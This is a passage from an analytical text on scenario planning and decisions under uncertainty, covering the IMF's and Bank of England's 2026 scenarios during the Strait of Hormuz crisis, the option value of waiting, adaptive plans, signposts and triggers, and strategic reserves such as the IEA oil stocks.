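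Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried a simplified version of the idea on its forecasting site, Foretell. *Future Indices* describes how CSET chose measurable quantities that reflect broad concepts, such as tension between the United States and China, and combined the forecasts for them. This showed that the method is practical, but no published trial appears to test whether people who get scenarios with question clusters make better decisions than people who get the scenarios alone.

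### Scenarios that nobody uses

Many organisations write scenarios and then ignore them. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe an American transport company whose managers had a lively debate about the future of electric trucks but were reluctant to show top executives their scenarios, which seemed too speculative. At a city water utility, most operational managers did not know what to do with the scenarios they received. When someone proposed another exercise ten years later, few people were interested.

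European defence before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a more serious example. A German military study in 2017 described six possible futures to 2040, including a new confrontation between East and West. RAND had found in war games that Russian forces could reach the capitals of Estonia and Latvia within 60 hours. NATO did station troops in the Baltic states and Poland from 2017, though Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 was already sufficient reason to do so. But on the day of the invasion, the head of the German army wrote that his force was "more or less bare". Three days later the government announced a €100 billion fund for the armed forces.

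European governments also had other uses for the money, and many profited from trade with Russia, so better scenarios might not have led them to spend more. But a scenario without a probability is easy to set aside, because a minister can agree that a war is possible and still think it too unlikely to justify the spending. Planners could have stated how likely the war would have to be for larger ammunition stocks to be worth buying. A minister who opposed buying them would then have had to argue that the real risk was lower.

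Scenarios seem to have more effect when managers tie them to particular projects. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a chemical company they call Alchemy, which tested its supply chain plans for Asia against four scenarios in about 2011. By mid-2014, projects that suited most of the scenarios were going ahead smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one. Both men have spent years developing and teaching the method, and one company's experience cannot show that it would have done worse without scenarios.

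### Keeping the story apart from the forecast

The studies suggest that scenarios can widen the range of outcomes people consider and make them more willing to choose flexible plans. None of the experiments with students or transport experts shows that scenarios made forecasts of real events more accurate, and Tetlock's results suggest that scenarios can make probability estimates worse.

A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of each outcome before anyone writes the stories, using base rates and making sure the chances add up to 100%. The forecaster may later have good reason to change an estimate if the stories bring up a cause or fact that the forecaster had missed, but not just because they make an outcome easier to imagine.

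Suppose the magnet manufacturer's analyst puts the chance of an embargo at 6%. A €3 million reserve that would prevent a €40 million loss is worth buying only if the chance is above 7.5%, so the firm does not buy it. The analyst then writes the Squeeze story, and an embargo starts to feel more like a 15% risk. The story contains no new information about China's intentions, so the estimate should stay at 6%. But it shows that the firm could not easily buy magnets elsewhere, which might raise the preventable loss to €60 million. At that loss, the reserve is worth buying if the chance of an embargo is above 5%, so the firm should buy it even though the estimate is still 6%.

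## What happened when the IMF and the Bank of England turned to scenarios in 2026?

Most experiments on scenario planning involve students or one-day workshops, but in 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Bank of England used scenarios in a real crisis. War in the Middle East began on 28 February, and the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil, closed. Nobody knew when it would reopen or what oil would cost until then. Both institutions responded by publishing several scenarios. Economists produced them by running their models several times with different assumptions about energy prices and how people would react to them, whereas Shell's scenarios were written stories.

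### The IMF's reference forecast

The IMF usually publishes a baseline forecast for the world economy, which many governments and banks use in their own plans. In April 2026 it published a "reference forecast" instead. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) explains that it was hard to settle on consistent assumptions during a war. The staff therefore assumed that the disruption would fade by mid-2026, in line with oil futures prices on 10 March.

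The IMF's *Global Prospects and Policies* (2026), the first chapter of that outlook, adds two worse cases. In the adverse case, the price of oil is 80% higher than the IMF had expected in January, then mostly falls back in 2027. In the severe case, the price is twice what the IMF had expected and stays there through 2027. In both, people also come to expect higher inflation, and lenders charge companies more for credit. The last row of the table gives the IMF's forecast six months later.

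| Forecast | World growth, 2026 and 2027 | Inflation, 2026 and 2027 | Oil price per barrel, 2026 and 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (April) | 3.1%, 3.2% | 4.4%, 3.7% | $82, $76 |
| Adverse (April) | 2.5%, 3.0% | 5.4%, 3.9% | about $100, about $75 |
| Severe (April) | about 2%, 2.2% | 5.8%, 6.1% | about $110, about $125 |
| New baseline (October) | 3.1%, 3.4% | 4.7%, 4.1% | $96, $87 |

The reference forecast was the mildest of the three April cases. The IMF gave none of them a probability, and said only that the worse ones would become more likely the longer the fighting lasted. According to the foreword to the outlook (IMF, 2026), the reference forecast followed financial markets in early March and the adverse case roughly followed those at the end of March, so the adverse case was based on more recent prices when the outlook was published on 14 April. The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier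 Gourinchas, told reporters minutes after the release that the outlook might already be out of date and that the adverse case looked increasingly likely, according to TELS Global's *The IMF's "adverse scenario" looks increasingly likely* (2026).

For a while he seemed to have been too gloomy. Ceasefires and a memorandum of understanding between Iran and the United States brought oil prices down, and in July the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) noted that futures implied an average of $78 for the year, below the reference forecast. Then the conflict escalated again. In October the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) returned to a baseline, which assumes that oil will average $95.74 in 2026. The IMF now expected the strait to reopen only in March 2027, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026).

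### Which case came closest?

The October figures for 2026 are still forecasts, but the year was mostly over. The oil price ended up about three-quarters of the way from the reference case to the adverse one, while growth matched the reference case. Inflation in 2026 was nearer the reference case, but the IMF's new inflation forecast for 2027 was higher than in the adverse case, because it no longer expected oil to become cheap again so soon.

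A government that had relied on the whole adverse scenario would have been roughly right about oil but wrong about growth. The IMF estimated in October that closing the strait would have cut world growth by 0.9 percentage points if nobody had adapted. Producers rerouted oil from the Gulf, other countries pumped more, and buyers ran down their stocks, which reduced the loss to about 0.3 points.

That is not far below the 0.4 points or more that the adverse case had attributed to energy prices. The rest of the loss predicted in that case came from tighter credit and rising inflation expectations. In January, before the war, the IMF had forecast growth of 3.3%. Subtracting 0.3 points gives 3.0%, so other factors must have added about 0.1 points on balance. A boom in AI investment was a large part of this, and none of the three April cases depended on how strong that boom would be.

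The world growth figure also averaged over large differences between countries. In April the IMF expected Saudi Arabia's economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, and in October it expected it to shrink by 3.3%. It expected the economies of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by more than 10%. For a finance ministry in the Gulf, the reference forecast was badly wrong, and a global scenario was in any case a poor substitute for one about its own exports.

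### The fan chart and the Bernanke review

The Bank of England was already arguing about how to present its forecasts before the war. For years its main tool was the fan chart, which shows a central projection for inflation inside shaded bands that widen further into the future. If the widths are right, inflation should fall in the darkest band 30 times out of 100 and somewhere inside the fan 90 times out of 100. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, whose nine members set interest rates, could also stretch the fan upwards or downwards to show where it saw more risk.

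The Bank's central projection assumes that interest rates will follow the path financial markets imply, so readers had to infer the Bank's own view of rates from its inflation forecast. If the Bank forecast that inflation would fall below its 2% target in three years' time, it was hinting that rates would not need to rise as far as markets expected.

After inflation reached 11% in 2022, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (Aikman and Barwell, 2026) lists his main recommendations from 2024: retire the fan chart, make more use of scenarios, and give less prominence to the central forecast. He also criticised the Bank's forecasting systems but found its forecasting record about as good as that of other central banks.

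In January 2026 the Bank published its first evaluation of its own forecasts. Its staff replaced the assumptions about energy prices, interest rates and government spending in the August 2021 forecast with the actual figures, which removed much of the error in predicting peak inflation. The largest mistakes came from global shocks, above all the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine.

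Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, thinks it strange to call this a failure. In his June speech, *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026) compared doing so to marking this week's homework with last week's answers. He is right that the evaluation found the models mostly not at fault. But a household or firm deciding on a mortgage in 2021 needed to know what inflation would be, and better models would not have solved that problem, because the Bank's forecast was right only if there was no war.

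### Three scenarios in place of a forecast

In February 2026 the Bank of England expected inflation to fall to 2% by the third quarter, but by March inflation was 3.3%. In April the Bank published no central forecast. It had done this only once before in recent memory, early in the Covid pandemic, when it published a single illustrative scenario instead. The Bank's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) has three scenarios, which differ in energy prices and in "second-round effects", where workers win higher pay and firms raise prices to make up for higher energy costs, making inflation last longer.

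| Scenario | Energy prices | Second-round effects | Peak inflation | Inflation after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fall as futures markets expect | None, because households cut their spending | A little over 3.5% | A little below 2% |
| B | Peak at a similar level but stay higher for longer | Modest | A little over 3.5% | Close to 2% |
| C | Rise sharply and stay high | Strong | Over 6% | About 2.5% |

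The committee voted 8–1 to keep its interest rate at 3.75%. One member wanted 4%.

The Bank of England brought back its central projection in July, alongside scenarios. By then the ceasefire had lowered energy prices, and the Bank expected inflation to peak at 3.2% around the end of the year and to be 2.1% at the end of 2027. By November oil had risen to about $108 a barrel, and the Bank raised its forecast for the end of 2027 to 4.0%. Its November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) forecasts that inflation will reach about 5% in mid-2027, roughly midway between the peaks in Scenarios B and C. The committee raised its rate to 4%, again by a vote of 8–1, with one member preferring 4.25%.

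The November report has a central projection and two scenarios. In the "adverse inflation" scenario, oil is about 30% more expensive than in the central projection and second-round effects are stronger. In the "weaker demand" scenario, energy prices are the same as in the central projection, but people and firms run out of savings and spend less, so there are no second-round effects.

| Inflation at the end of the year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
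|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central projection | 3.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Adverse inflation | 4.0% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Weaker demand | 3.8% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The Bank also kept its fan charts, despite Bernanke's advice. It now sets their width only from its forecasting errors since 2004, leaving out the pandemic, and no longer skews them to show its judgement of the risks. The charts therefore show the usual size of the Bank's errors, and readers have to look to the scenarios to see in which direction the committee fears its current forecast will be wrong.

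None of the Bank's three November cases includes a lasting peace, though the Bank acknowledges that one could make energy prices fall faster than futures markets expect. A benign outcome had looked likely in June but had not happened by autumn. Scenarios can easily follow the latest news in this way, especially when they start from market prices.

### For and against a central forecast

Taylor's speech is the fullest defence of the central forecast, although he thinks the old one had serious faults. His main argument is that the Bank needs one because economists build each scenario by changing something in a baseline, so any error in the baseline carries over into the scenarios. To make the point, he showed the ordinary forecast that the Bank could have published in April, using futures prices for energy and the staff's usual judgement of second-round effects. This forecast, which he called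 Scenario T for "traditional", lay between A and B.

He also thinks that households, firms and investors need to know the most likely path, and that markets and commentators will supply one if the Bank does not. Readers tend to treat the middle of three scenarios as the forecast anyway. That was partly reasonable in April, because Scenarios A, B and T were all fairly near the centre of the range of likely outcomes. Scenario C was an extreme case, with energy prices set by staff at about the 95th percentile of what options traders expected.

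Without that information, a reader might have given the three scenarios equal weight and expected inflation to peak at about 4.4%, well above what the Bank thought most likely. Even 4.4% now looks too low. This doesn't show that equal weights were right, but it does show that relying on a central forecast in April would have left people poorly prepared.

The case against a central forecast is strongest at such moments. Taylor grants that scenarios avoid the false precision of a single path, and says uncertainty about the war was a key reason for dropping the forecast. He also describes how the old forecast went wrong in calmer times. Between February 2025 and February 2026 the Bank repeatedly lowered its inflation forecasts and raised its unemployment estimates. He partly blames the market path for interest rates, which has been a poor guide to what the Bank later did. That path is usually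 higher than the rates investors expect because it includes compensation for risk. To keep forecast inflation near 2% with rates that high, the Bank had to assume a recovery in spending that did not happen.

This is an argument for fixing the forecast rather than scrapping it. Taylor would replace the market path for interest rates with one from the Bank's own models, as Sweden's central bank does. According to Aikman and Barwell, academics and market economists who follow the Bank have also debated whether the committee should publish its preferred interest rates, a question Bernanke's review did not address.

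Taylor's most practical criticism of the April scenarios is that energy prices and second-round effects both increased from A to C, so a reader could not tell how much each contributed. He made rough calculations for all nine combinations of three energy paths and three strengths of second-round effects. Energy prices accounted for most of the differences in the first year. Second-round effects made little difference until the second and third years, so by the time the Bank could see them clearly, it would be late to respond.

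He also suggests attaching rough probabilities to scenarios and keeping a library of scenarios under review, as the European Central Bank does, so that staff don't have to invent them in a hurry. Probabilities would have helped most with the IMF's outlook, where many readers could reasonably have assumed the mildest case was the most likely.

Scenarios did help the Bank explain how it would respond to events. When it asked market participants where its rate would be at the end of 2026 in Scenarios A, B and C, their answers broadly matched Taylor's view of how the committee would react. They would have learned much less from a single forecast about what the Bank would do if the war got worse.

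### Did the oil estimates change without explanation?

The Financial Times, as summarised in Traders Union's *Bank of England oil shock forecasts face credibility questions*, argued that the April scenarios contradicted the Bank's earlier work. In August 2025 the Bank had published multipliers, which are estimates of how much a given rise in the oil price changes inflation and output. The newspaper applied them to the February 2026 forecast, using the April energy prices. For Scenario B, this produced much higher inflation than the Bank had published. The gap for growth was even larger, and one set of multipliers implied a moderate recession by mid-2027.

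The published growth figures hardly differed between scenarios. Oil peaked at about $108 in B and above $127 in C, yet growth in the second quarter of 2027 was between 0.5% and 0.8% in all three. Part of the reason is that the scenarios assume households cut their spending more in A than in B, which offsets the benefit of cheaper energy in A. This does not explain why growth is so similar in B and C, since C has both more expensive energy and higher inflation.

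The newspaper conceded that the August multipliers may be the ones that are wrong, because they are three to four times as large as those of other major central banks. Later forecasts provide weak evidence for this. In November the Bank forecast growth of 2.2% over the year to the end of 2026, up from its July forecast of 1.2%, even though energy prices had risen. But investment in AI and households' willingness to save less also supported growth. The Bank has nevertheless continued to assume small effects. In its November adverse scenario, much higher oil and gas prices reduce growth in 2027 only from 1.0% to 0.8%.

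The complaint about the missing explanation is fair even if the April figures were better. According to Traders Union, the April report did not mention the August multipliers, so a company that had used them to plan for high oil prices could not tell whether the Bank had abandoned them. Bernanke had asked for scenarios that were consistent with one another, and a sentence saying that staff now thought the earlier estimates were too large would have helped a lot.

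### Which interest rate holds up in every case?

The Bank of England's February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) said that scenarios help the committee consider how well different interest-rate policies might perform. In April the Bank did only part of this. Staff calculated the interest rates that simple rules would recommend in each scenario, and the rates for scenario C were well above what markets expected. But the Bank admitted that the rules assume everyone knows which scenario is coming. The rates for C are therefore what the rules would recommend once C is certain, but the committee had to decide in April without knowing which scenario would happen.

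The IMF called for policies that are "robust to alternative states of the world". It advised central banks to ignore the direct effect of higher energy prices as long as people's inflation expectations stayed steady, and to raise rates firmly if those expectations began to rise. A central bank could follow this advice without knowing how long the war would last. The advice is sensible, but the IMF did not use its three cases to test it against other policies.

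The Bank came closer in November by using the same market path for interest rates in all three of its cases, so the inflation table above shows how one policy would fare in each. That path would leave inflation in 2029 at 2.2% in the worst case and 1.2% in the mildest. Staff then calculated a separate best path for each case, using a model that penalises missing the inflation target, large swings in output and abrupt changes in rates. Even in the weaker demand scenario, the best path has rates rising over the next few quarters. The quarter-point increase in November therefore looked reasonable in all three cases, though the committee justified it mainly by the inflation already on its way.

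The Bank did not publish how each path would perform if a different case came about, but its figures allow a rough estimate. On average, the best path is 0.7 percentage points higher in the adverse scenario than in the central projection, and 0.5 points lower in the weaker demand scenario. The table gives the regret of each path, assuming that the harm from setting the wrong rate grows with the square of the error, so that an error of 0.5 points causes 0.25 units of harm and an error of 1 point causes 1 unit.

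| Chosen path, relative to the best one for the central projection | Central projection | Adverse inflation | Weaker demand | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points lower | 0.25 | 1.44 | 0 | 1.44 |
| The same | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 points higher | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 points higher | 0.49 | 0 | 1.44 | 1.44 |

The minimax-regret path is only 0.1 points above the central one, so a committee that planned for the central projection alone would have done nearly as well. If rates that are too low do twice as much harm as rates that are too high, the gap rises to about 0.2 points. Adding the missing peace scenario changes the result more. If the best path with peace were a full point below the central one, the minimax-regret path would be 0.15 points below the central one instead of 0.1 points above it. In all three cases, the minimax-regret path differs from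 the central one by less than the quarter point by which the Bank normally moves its rate.

A three-year average also hides the committee's decision about whether to act before second-round effects appeared. In November the Bank discussed how long a change in interest rates takes to have its full effect on inflation. Estimates range from about nine months to four years. If the delay is short, the Bank can wait for evidence, but if it is long, waiting lets higher pay and prices take hold. The Bank concluded that acting early "may be a more robust strategy" than counting on rates to work quickly.

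This is the closest it came to choosing a policy for holding up in several futures, but it did not quantify the comparison. Acting early would do the most harm in the weaker demand scenario, where output is already 1.8% below capacity at the end of 2027 and unemployment reaches 5.5% a year later.

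## When is it better to wait, act in stages or hold reserves?

In November 2026 the Bank of England had to choose between raising interest rates early and waiting to see whether wages would follow energy prices. Governments and companies face a similar choice whenever events may soon settle a political question. Waiting costs money, but it can keep them from making a commitment they can't undo.

### What it is worth to wait

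Suppose a company wants to build a magnet factory that costs €100 million. The factory will be worth €160 million if a subsidy survives next year's election and €40 million if it doesn't. The company could wait a year to find out, but would then pay €10 million more to build.

If the subsidy has a 60% chance of surviving, building now is worth 0.6 × 160 + 0.4 × 40 − 100, or €12 million on average. The usual rule favors building whenever a project's expected value exceeds its cost, as it does here. Waiting is worth more, 0.6 × 50, or €30 million, because the company then builds only if the subsidy survives, for a profit of €50 million, and otherwise loses nothing. The €18 million difference is the option value, the value of being able to decide later with more information.

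If the subsidy has a 90% chance of surviving, building now has an expected value of €48 million and waiting €45 million. Waiting costs the company €10 million if the subsidy survives and saves it €60 million if it doesn't. If p is the chance of survival, the company should build now when 10p is greater than 60 × (1 − p), that is, when p is above about 86%.

Ben Bernanke worked out a general version of this rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980, published in a journal in 1983). A firm should commit only when delay costs more than the chance that later news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the loss from that mistake. A larger possible gain doesn't change the break-even. If the factory were worth €300 million with the subsidy, the break-even would still be 86%, because the company would collect the larger profit whether it built now or later. (In practice,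 a more profitable factory also loses more from a year's delay.) A smaller possible loss lowers the break-even. If the company could sell a failed factory for €70 million instead of €40 million, the break-even would fall to 75%.

The value of waiting can be large. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a factory that makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest the factory's output is worth $1,100 on average, but a firm should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642. McDonald and Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under plausible assumptions it can be best to wait until a project is worth twice its cost. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) made this approach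 standard among economists.

Waiting is useful only if the company learns something. Suppose the election may be inconclusive, and the company must decide after a year in any case. If the question were still open then, it would spend €110 million on a factory worth €112 million on average, a gain of only €2 million. At a 60% chance of survival, waiting then beats building now only if there is more than about a 36% chance that the question will be settled within the year. Bernanke noted that uncertainty which will not soon clear is no reason to wait. After China's two-month extension of its pause on export controls, for example, a buyer who waits until 10 January may learn only that there is another deadline in March.

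### Building in stages

Companies can often do part of a project and leave the rest for later. Suppose the company can spend €5 million of the €100 million now on design and permits. It could then start building straight after the election, which would cut the cost of delay from €10 million to €2 million.

| Chance the subsidy survives | Build now | Wait a year | Get permits now, build after the election |
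|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −24 | 15 | 13.9 |
| 60% | 12 | 30 | 32.8 |
| 90% | 48 | 45 | 51.7 |

Getting the permits first is the best plan if the subsidy's chance of survival is between about 38% and 96%, so the company hardly needs a forecast. But this depends on how much time the permits save. If they cut the cost of delay only to €8 million, the range shrinks to between 71% and 87%. Projects that have started are also hard to stop, and a manager who has spent €5 million on permits may find reasons to build even if the subsidy ends.

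### When everybody waits

Many firms seem to hold back on investment when policy is uncertain. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, built an index by counting articles in ten American newspapers that mention the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "Congress" or "regulation". A rise as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 foreshadows a fall of about 6% in investment. They acknowledge that governments often change policy because the economy is weakening, so the uncertainty may not cause the fall. But they found that firms that sell more to the government cut investment more when policy uncertainty rises, which a general slump would not easily explain.

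When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, 45% of nearly 1,000 executives surveyed that April said they would cut investment over the next six months because of policy uncertainty, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Uncertainty over Trade Policy Will Cut Hiring and Investment, Say Business Execs* (2025). The average planned cut across all the firms was 16%.

These were only plans. Caldara, Ferrante and colleagues (2026) studied actual spending in *Trade Policy Sentiment and Corporate Investment*. They used a language model to score what companies told investors about tariffs, then compared 830 firms worried about tariffs with a weighted mix of unworried firms that matched their earlier investment. Over 2025, investment grew about 7.5 percentage points less at the worried firms.

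Waiting explains only part of this gap, because tariffs also raise costs. Among the worried firms' calls that discussed investment, only about 10% mentioned postponing it, and about 8% mentioned bringing it forward. The gap reached roughly 15 points by the end of the year, even though finance chiefs had reported less uncertainty from the third quarter (Cyprus Mail, *US CFO optimism rises as tariff uncertainty eases, Fed survey shows*, 2025). If firms had mainly been waiting for news, the gap should have started to close. The comparison group also included much of the boom in AI spending. Caldara and colleagues found almost no correlation between firms' views on AI and on tariffs, but their check counts every call equally, so a few very large spenders could still have widened the gap.

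The damage is hard to see in national figures. American business investment rose by nearly 6% in 2025, most of it related to AI, according to TD Economics' *US Business Investment Outlook 2026* (2026). Ferrante, Prestipino and colleagues (2026), in *Tariffs, Investment, and the Missing Trade Collapse*, estimate that economic activity would have shrunk by 0.7% without the investment boom. The ICC's *The cost of policy uncertainty on investment* (2026) estimates that policy uncertainty reduced business investment across ten large economies by $202 billion in 2025. The ICC is a business lobby that campaigns for predictable policy, so its estimate may be too high.

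A pause that makes sense for each firm can be bad for all of them, because one firm's investment is another's sales. Bernanke imagined an energy-importing economy whose suppliers have formed a cartel. Firms can build factories that use either a lot of energy or a little, and both kinds would make some profit. While firms are unsure whether the cartel will last, they may build neither, and then rush to invest once they know. He pointed out that economists disagree about whether this is wasteful. In Keynesian models the pause causes a recession, while in others it is an efficient way to avoid building the wrong factories.

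Governments cause some of this uncertainty and can reduce it. In the factory example, a government that wanted the company to build this year could pay it €18 million. It could instead persuade the opposition to back the subsidy, or sign a contract that its successor cannot cancel. If either step raised the subsidy's chance of survival from 60% to above 86%, the company would build without the payment. Pindyck thought stability and credibility might do more for investment than tax incentives.

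### Plans that change with events

A planner who expects to learn more later can decide in advance how to respond. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, did this for London's flood defences in its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012. It didn't know how far the sea would rise this century. For the first 25 years or so, it planned to maintain the existing walls and the Thames Barrier and to protect land that new defences might need. It would track ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closed. It listed several options for later, such as upgrading the barrier or building a new one downstream, without choosing among them.

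After about ten years the agency reviewed the plan, and in 2023 it brought forward the date for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. This is how an adaptive plan should work, though the walls' many owners still have to find the money.

Dutch researchers developed a similar method called adaptive pathways. They draw something like a metro map. Each line is a measure, such as higher dikes, and ends at the conditions in which that measure would no longer be enough. The stations show where planners could switch to another measure. The Dutch government takes a similar approach to planning its flood protection and fresh water supply, and reviews its main decisions every six years.

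Assumption-based planning, the RAND method that starts by listing what a plan takes for granted, leads to the same kind of plan. Its users add actions that make an assumption more likely to hold and hedges in case it fails. A manufacturer that buys its magnets from China might end up with a plan like this.

| Step | For the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Act now on what helps in most futures | Test magnets from a second supplier and hold three months' stock |
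| Name the assumption that matters most | China grants export licences within about 45 days |
| Choose a signpost | The average wait for a licence |
| Set a trigger | An average wait of over 60 days, two months running |
| Prepare the next step | Sign a contract that lets the firm order from the second supplier at short notice |

The trigger has to leave enough time to act. If the second supplier needs seven months to deliver and the stock lasts three, the firm needs at least four months' warning.

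### How political signposts fail

Even a physical signpost can mislead. In the winter of 2013–14 the Thames Barrier closed 50 times, about as often as engineers think it can reliably close in a year. But 41 of those closures were for river flooding after exceptional rain, and in the next few winters the barrier closed only a handful of times. A planner relying on one year's count would have started planning a new barrier too soon. Averaging over ten years avoids this mistake but delays a real warning.

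In politics there are fewer measurements and more noise. Suppose the manufacturer thinks an embargo has a 5% chance this year and would cost it €40 million. It could buy a reserve now for €3 million, or wait until licensing slows down and pay €6 million because others would be buying too. Suppose licensing slows down before 80% of embargoes, but also in 15% of years without one. Then only about 22% of slowdowns would be followed by an embargo.

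| Plan | Average cost this year |
|---|---|
| Buy the reserve now | €3 million |
| Never buy it | €2 million |
| Buy it if licences slow down | €1.5 million |
| The same, but half of the reserves arrive too late | €2.3 million |

The signpost is worth watching even though nearly four in five alarms are false. But if its warnings often come too late, following them is worse than doing nothing. The manufacturer could gain time by paying a supplier a small fee to keep magnets ready.

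An opponent can also watch the signpost and stay just short of the trigger. If China knew that foreign firms would leave once licences took 60 days, it could keep the wait at 55. A firm should therefore keep its trigger private and watch several facts that are hard to fake, such as shipments and prices, and not only official statements. A government may prefer to announce its trigger to deter the other side, but it then has to act if the trigger is reached.

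When a trigger for action is reached, often nobody acts. European Union governments agreed in the 1990s that a member whose budget deficit stayed above 3% of its output could eventually face fines. In November 2003 France and Germany were both over the limit, and finance ministers suspended the procedure against them. The ministers who had to decide were colleagues of those the decision would hurt, and several expected to need the same leniency. Triggers work better when the response happens automatically unless someone stops it. Under a manufacturer's supply contract, for example, an order could go out automatically after two slow months unless a named manager cancels it in writing.

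### Reserves and second suppliers

A reserve helps whatever the reason supplies stop. At a 5% chance of an embargo, the €3 million reserve is not worth buying for the embargo alone, since the chance has to be above 7.5%. But it would also help if the supplier's factory burned down (say a 2% chance), a war closed the shipping route (2%) or a strike shut the port (3%). The chance of at least one of the four is about 11.5%, so if each would cause a similar loss, the reserve is worth buying.

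A second supplier has the same advantage and can also last longer than a stockpile, but its cost is permanent. In the earlier supply table, splitting purchases earns €20 million less than staying with one supplier if trade remains open. A second supplier may also offer less protection than it appears to, because two magnet makers in different countries could both buy their metals from China. A manager should therefore trace each supplier's own suppliers.

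Reserves and second suppliers work best together, because a reserve can cover the months the second supplier needs to expand. Kozlova, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Multichoice Modeling*, point out that studies of option value usually consider one kind of flexibility at a time. They give the example of a carmaker's battery supply, where the right amount of stock depends on the carmaker's choice of suppliers, contracts and transport routes. They tested their method on other cases, such as mortgages, but did not model this one.

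### The oil stocks of 2026

The largest recent test of a reserve came after the Strait of Hormuz closed. Within two weeks of the start of the war, exports through the strait had fallen below a tenth of their usual level. Industrial countries had founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974 to coordinate their response to oil shortages. Its 32 members held over 1.2 billion barrels in emergency stocks, and companies held another 600 million under government orders (IEA, 2026). On 11 March the members agreed to release 400 million barrels, their largest release ever. The United States promised 172 million and Japan 80 million, according to Enerdata's *IEA member countries agree to release 400 mbl from oil stocks* (2026).

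Holding the stocks did not require forecasting a war with Iran, but they were small compared with the lost supply. About 20 million barrels a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2025, so the release of 400 million barrels equalled about 20 days of that flow. AOG Digital's *IEA Unleashes Record 400M Barrel Oil Stockpile Release Amid Iran War Disruptions* reports that oil prices rose by nearly 5% on the day of the announcement. Iran was attacking more ships that day, so prices might have risen further without the release.

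IEA members had released about 330 million barrels by mid-October, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). That is roughly 1.5 million barrels a day, less than a tenth of the flow lost at the worst point. The IMF's estimate of how far adaptation protected world growth does not show how much of the benefit came from these stocks.

The reserves also did not quite match the shortage. Wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries, and by October diesel was at record prices in many countries, but most stocks outside Europe were crude oil. The IEA agreed to speed up the remaining releases and prioritize diesel (Abnett and Hansen, 2026, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*). Some governments and analysts doubted that this added much new oil.

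Using a reserve is also a decision about waiting, because a barrel sold in March is not available in December. Raw Story's *Trump drains emergency stockpile as experts shoot down his 'for nothing' fix* (2026) reports that the American reserve was down to 270.5 million barrels on 27 November, almost exactly its record low of August 1982. That is 38% of its capacity, and the IMF did not expect the strait to reopen before March 2027. Energy Factbook's *U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026) recounts that the United States took more than 30 years to fill the reserve and sold only about 17 million barrels during the 1991 Gulf War. Selling early in a crisis makes sense if the crisis will be short or if high prices are already doing serious harm. If the crisis may last, a government should decide in advance how much to keep in case things get worse.

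Holding oil is expensive mainly because it ties up money. At $70 a barrel, 1.2 billion barrels are worth $84 billion, and 4% interest on that is about $3.4 billion a year, not counting tanks and pumps. A 2013 study for the IEA estimated the full cost at about $7 to $10 a barrel each year and the benefit at about $50. The benefit estimate depends on how often crises are expected to happen, which is the kind of forecast a reserve is supposed to make unnecessary. Governments can also profit by selling in a crisis, but only if they wait for prices to fall before refilling.

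### When waiting is the wrong choice

Pindyck says a firm may have to act quickly when a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one firm, or when a lease or patent is about to expire. In the factory example, if the subsidy has an 80% chance of surviving, building now is worth €36 million and waiting is worth €40 million. A 10% chance that a rival takes the only suitable site during the year would make the two equal. If the subsidy has only a 60% chance of surviving, the rival would have to be 60% likely to take the site for the two to be equal. A vague fear of losing the chance is therefore a poor reason to hurry when the project is doubtful.

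Waiting is also a mistake when the other side gains from it. In February 2022, within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. If they had debated this publicly for a month, Russia could have moved much of the money. An opponent may also prolong the uncertainty on purpose. Each short extension of China's pause gives foreign buyers a reason to put off investing in other sources, which keeps them dependent on China. If the manufacturer suspects this, it should not expect the next deadline to settle anything, and should compare acting now with never acting.

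Finally, waiting can be the irreversible choice. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that developers should be slower to build on wild land, because they can build later but cannot restore the land once they have built on it. A shipowner with an empty tanker in the Gulf in late February 2026 was in the opposite position. Sailing out would have cost some fuel and a cargo, but the ship could have returned within days if the crisis had passed. Once the strait closed, a ship that had waited for clearer news could not leave.

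## How can investors protect themselves against political shocks?

Investors have to arrange most of their protection against political shocks beforehand. They can usually sell shares in seconds, but so can everyone else, and prices fall as soon as the news arrives. Even professional outlooks rarely name the event that goes on to move markets, so it makes sense to start with measures that don't depend on predicting it, such as holding shares in many countries and keeping each position small. Hedges against a particular event can cover some of the remaining risk, but they cost money.

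### Spreading holdings across countries

Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's *Credit Suisse Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2018* reports shareholder returns since 1900 in 23 countries. The table shows its after-inflation returns for five large markets in three bad periods.

| Market | 1939–48 | 1973–74 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | +34% | −71% | −33% |
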